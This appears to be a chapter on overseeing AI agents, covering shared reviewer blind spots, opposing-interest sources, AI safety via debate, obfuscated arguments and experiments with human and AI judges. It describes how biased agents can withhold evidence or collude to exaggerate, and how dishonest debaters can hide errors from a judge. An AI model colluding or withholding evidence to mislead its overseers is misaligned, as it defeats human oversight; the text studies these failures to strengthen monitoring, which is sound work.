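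Shared errors do more damage when the author checks its own work first. Suppose the release agent would make 1,000 mistakes over a year but catches and fixes 900 of them, and half of the remaining 100 fall in a blind spot it shares with the reviewing model. Suppose also that the company has measured the reviewer's miss rate as 10% on a general set of faults, with the misses following the same pattern as before. The reviewer will miss all 50 faults in the blind spot and about three of the others, so its miss rate on this agent's work is 53%.

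To get a meaningful figure, the company should test the reviewer on faults that the agent has already failed to catch. It can also give reviewers different evidence. One model could read the code, another could buy something on the website, and a person could check the bank's records. The two models may share training data or habits, but the person could see that payments had stopped even if neither model recognized the fault.

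### Sources with opposing interests

Reviewers can also agree because they all gain from the same verdict. If their developers all reward them for quick approvals, their approvals may all reflect that one incentive. An overseer can instead consult sources that gain from different verdicts.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As in the earlier disclosure example, the parties can leave out evidence but cannot fake it. The approver in that example faced one informed party and learned everything only because she drew the right conclusion from a missing score. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can protect a decision maker who does not reason this carefully and responds only to the evidence she is shown.

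Suppose the release agent gains from every approval, while a rival agent gains from every block. Both have the server's signed test results. The rival will show the approver the failed test if she is about to approve an unsafe release, and the release agent will show her the results that prove a release safe if she is about to block it. She doesn't have to notice what either agent left out, because the other has a reason to supply it.

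Relying on opposing parties works under three conditions. Whenever the overseer is about to make a wrong decision, at least one party must prefer the right one. That party must also have evidence that proves which decision is right. And the parties must not collude. Two agents that both want approval fail the first condition. If neither agent has noticed that the payment page is broken, they fail the second, however strongly they oppose each other, because opposition only gives them a reason to reveal what they already know.

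Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) considers experts who can lie without penalty. From one such expert, the approver could learn only a rough range for the truth. Battaglini shows that two biased experts can sometimes reveal the exact truth if the decision has at least two parts and their biases point in different directions.

For example, suppose the approver must decide what share of customers gets a release first and what share of the engineers' time to reserve for repairs. The right choices depend on two facts that both agents know. Agent A always wants the release to reach 10 percentage points more customers first than she does, but agrees with her about repair time. Agent B always wants 10 points more repair time, but agrees with her about customers. She should ask A only about repair time and B only about customers. Neither can gain by lying,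 because each answer affects only the part of the decision on which that agent shares her goal.

The agents could still gain by colluding. If each agent's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome it wants, each loses 10² = 100 when both are honest. If they agree to exaggerate by 5 points each, Agent A gets half of the extra customers it wants but also gets 5 points too much repair time, so it loses 5² + 5² = 50. Agent B also loses 50. Both are better off, while the approver's loss rises from 0 to 50.

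She also has to know each agent's bias to decide which question to ask it, and an AI agent's bias is hard to infer. If both agents were biased only about customers, even in opposite directions, she would have no unbiased agent to ask about customers. And the agents must know the facts exactly.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training and supervising AI systems by setting them against each other in a zero-sum game. Two systems receive a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

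Debate could let the judge settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 payments add up to a certain total, and the other disputes this. The first debater must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is also false, and the opponent picks it. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one payment is in dispute, and the judge can look it up.

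Irving and colleagues describe the potential gain from debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They assume a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning that her effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If she judges answers directly, she can settle questions in NP, the class of problems for which a correct answer comes with a short certificate she can check. If the debaters play optimally, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

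Suppose a judge wants to know whether the first player can force a win in a board game. A full proof may have to cover every possible reply to every move. In a debate, one side instead plays the moves it claims will win, the other plays its best replies, and the judge only has to check who won that game. The result is reliable only if both sides play perfectly, which real AI systems will not do.

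Supporters of debate hope that the honest side will have the advantage because a liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent only needs to expose one false part. In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents argue over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a simple program that saw only the few pixels the agents chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not fake pixels, so this result provides little evidence about debates in which the judge has to take statements on trust.

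The original theory also placed no limit on how much computation an honest debater might need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes versions of the game in which the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time.

### Errors that nobody can find

Debate can fail when both sides know that an argument contains an error but neither can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

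The opponent can prove with a fast test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the million claims must be false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take too long for any computer. If the opponent has to choose one range to dispute, it will almost certainly choose one without a factor and lose. The judge can't solve this by ruling against any argument that the opponent calls faulty, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat every honest argument by calling it faulty.

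In this example the judge could accept the fast test as evidence. The problem is more serious for questions without such a test, like whether a long argument about the safety of a new AI system is sound.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

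In the prime-number example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it cannot show that any of these estimates is badly wrong. But if the claims are treated as independent, the probability that all million are true is only about 37%. The prover has therefore not established that the number is prime, even though nobody has found a false claim.

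The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If the number really were prime, the estimator could give the same probabilities, and the prover might again be unable to show that they were wrong. The guarantee therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An honest prover must find such an argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

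### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. The release approver's position resembles consultancy, which can become more dangerous as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

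In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but it did not consistently help when the judge had the same information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. The judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, before and after reading an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

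| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate improved people's judgments, while consultancy did not. But individual judges started below the 50% expected from random guessing and ended only modestly above it. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This rise was not statistically significant, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

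Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though its decline might have been due to chance. In most settings, AI judges had no gain comparable to people's, and adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a clearer benefit on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Judges scored about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairs of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The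 changes in the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could easily have been due to chance.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Milgrom and Roberts' analysis, in which opposition helps if the opponent has useful evidence and the decision maker can verify it.

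Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An overseer could therefore get much of the benefit by asking a capable second model for one specific criticism and then checking it. For the approver, "this order charges the customer twice" is more useful than a long argument about whether the release is good, because she can place the order and check the charge.

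### Combining sources that disagree

When sources conflict, the approver can follow the majority, inspect a release after any alarm, or give less weight to sources that tend to err together. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 releases are faulty. She has five sources, each of which misses 10% of faulty releases and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. Three are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. The other two are independent of the copies and of each other.

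A missed fault costs the company 1,000, and an inspection always reveals whether there is a fault. The last two columns show the total cost for 1,000 releases when each inspection costs 5 or 100.

| Rule | Faults missed | False alarms | Cost at 5 per inspection | Cost at 100 per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five sources | 10 | 45 | 10,700 | 23,500 |
| Inspect after any alarm | 0.1 | 128 | 1,200 | 22,900 |
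| Count the copies as one source, then take the majority of three | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3,300 | 13,200 |

The simple majority does worst because the three copies always outvote the other two sources, so the approver gets the same answer as from asking one copy. Counting the copies as one source reduces both missed faults and false alarms.

Inspecting after any alarm catches almost every fault, but more than half of the inspections find nothing wrong. It is the cheapest rule here as long as an inspection costs less than about 22. It also suits systems that can stop safely. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. A false alarm delayed a train, but a missed fault could have caused a collision. But one unreliable source can stop the whole system, and people who see too many false alarms may start ignoring them.

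Weighting by independence is harder outside the example, because real models are rarely exact copies. Kohli tried standard methods for weighting judges, some of which used the correct answers to set the weights. The reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depended on the pattern of errors. In one test, mistakes shared by a few judges made the majority less reliable, yet the measured correlation fell, so the panel looked more independent. They recommend choosing a rule using trusted examples, about 100 in their experiments. On each of eight sets of factual claims, this procedure selected a simple majority.

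No rule can detect a fault that every source misses. If all five sources shared the blind spot described earlier, even the any-alarm rule would miss at least five of the 100 faults. Finding one source that works differently would then help more than adjusting the weights.

Sources should also give their verdicts before they talk to one another. In some of Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they adopted one. The final verdict was then closer to unanimous but no better informed. If the approver collects the verdicts separately, she can see the original disagreement and ask about it.

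She should also consider what each source stands to gain. A red mark from an agent that wants approval deserves more weight than a green one. A rival rewarded for every block has the opposite incentive, so she should ask it for evidence she can check.

Some apparent conflicts disappear when she asks what information each source had. Suppose four models read the code and find nothing wrong, but the bank reports that completed payments have fallen by half. If the release fails only on recent customers' accounts, none of the models had the data that would reveal the failure, so their verdicts are hardly evidence against the bank's report, even though they outnumber it. The fall might also have a harmless cause, such as a holiday. She can check whether the release is failing by trying to buy something through a recent customer's account.
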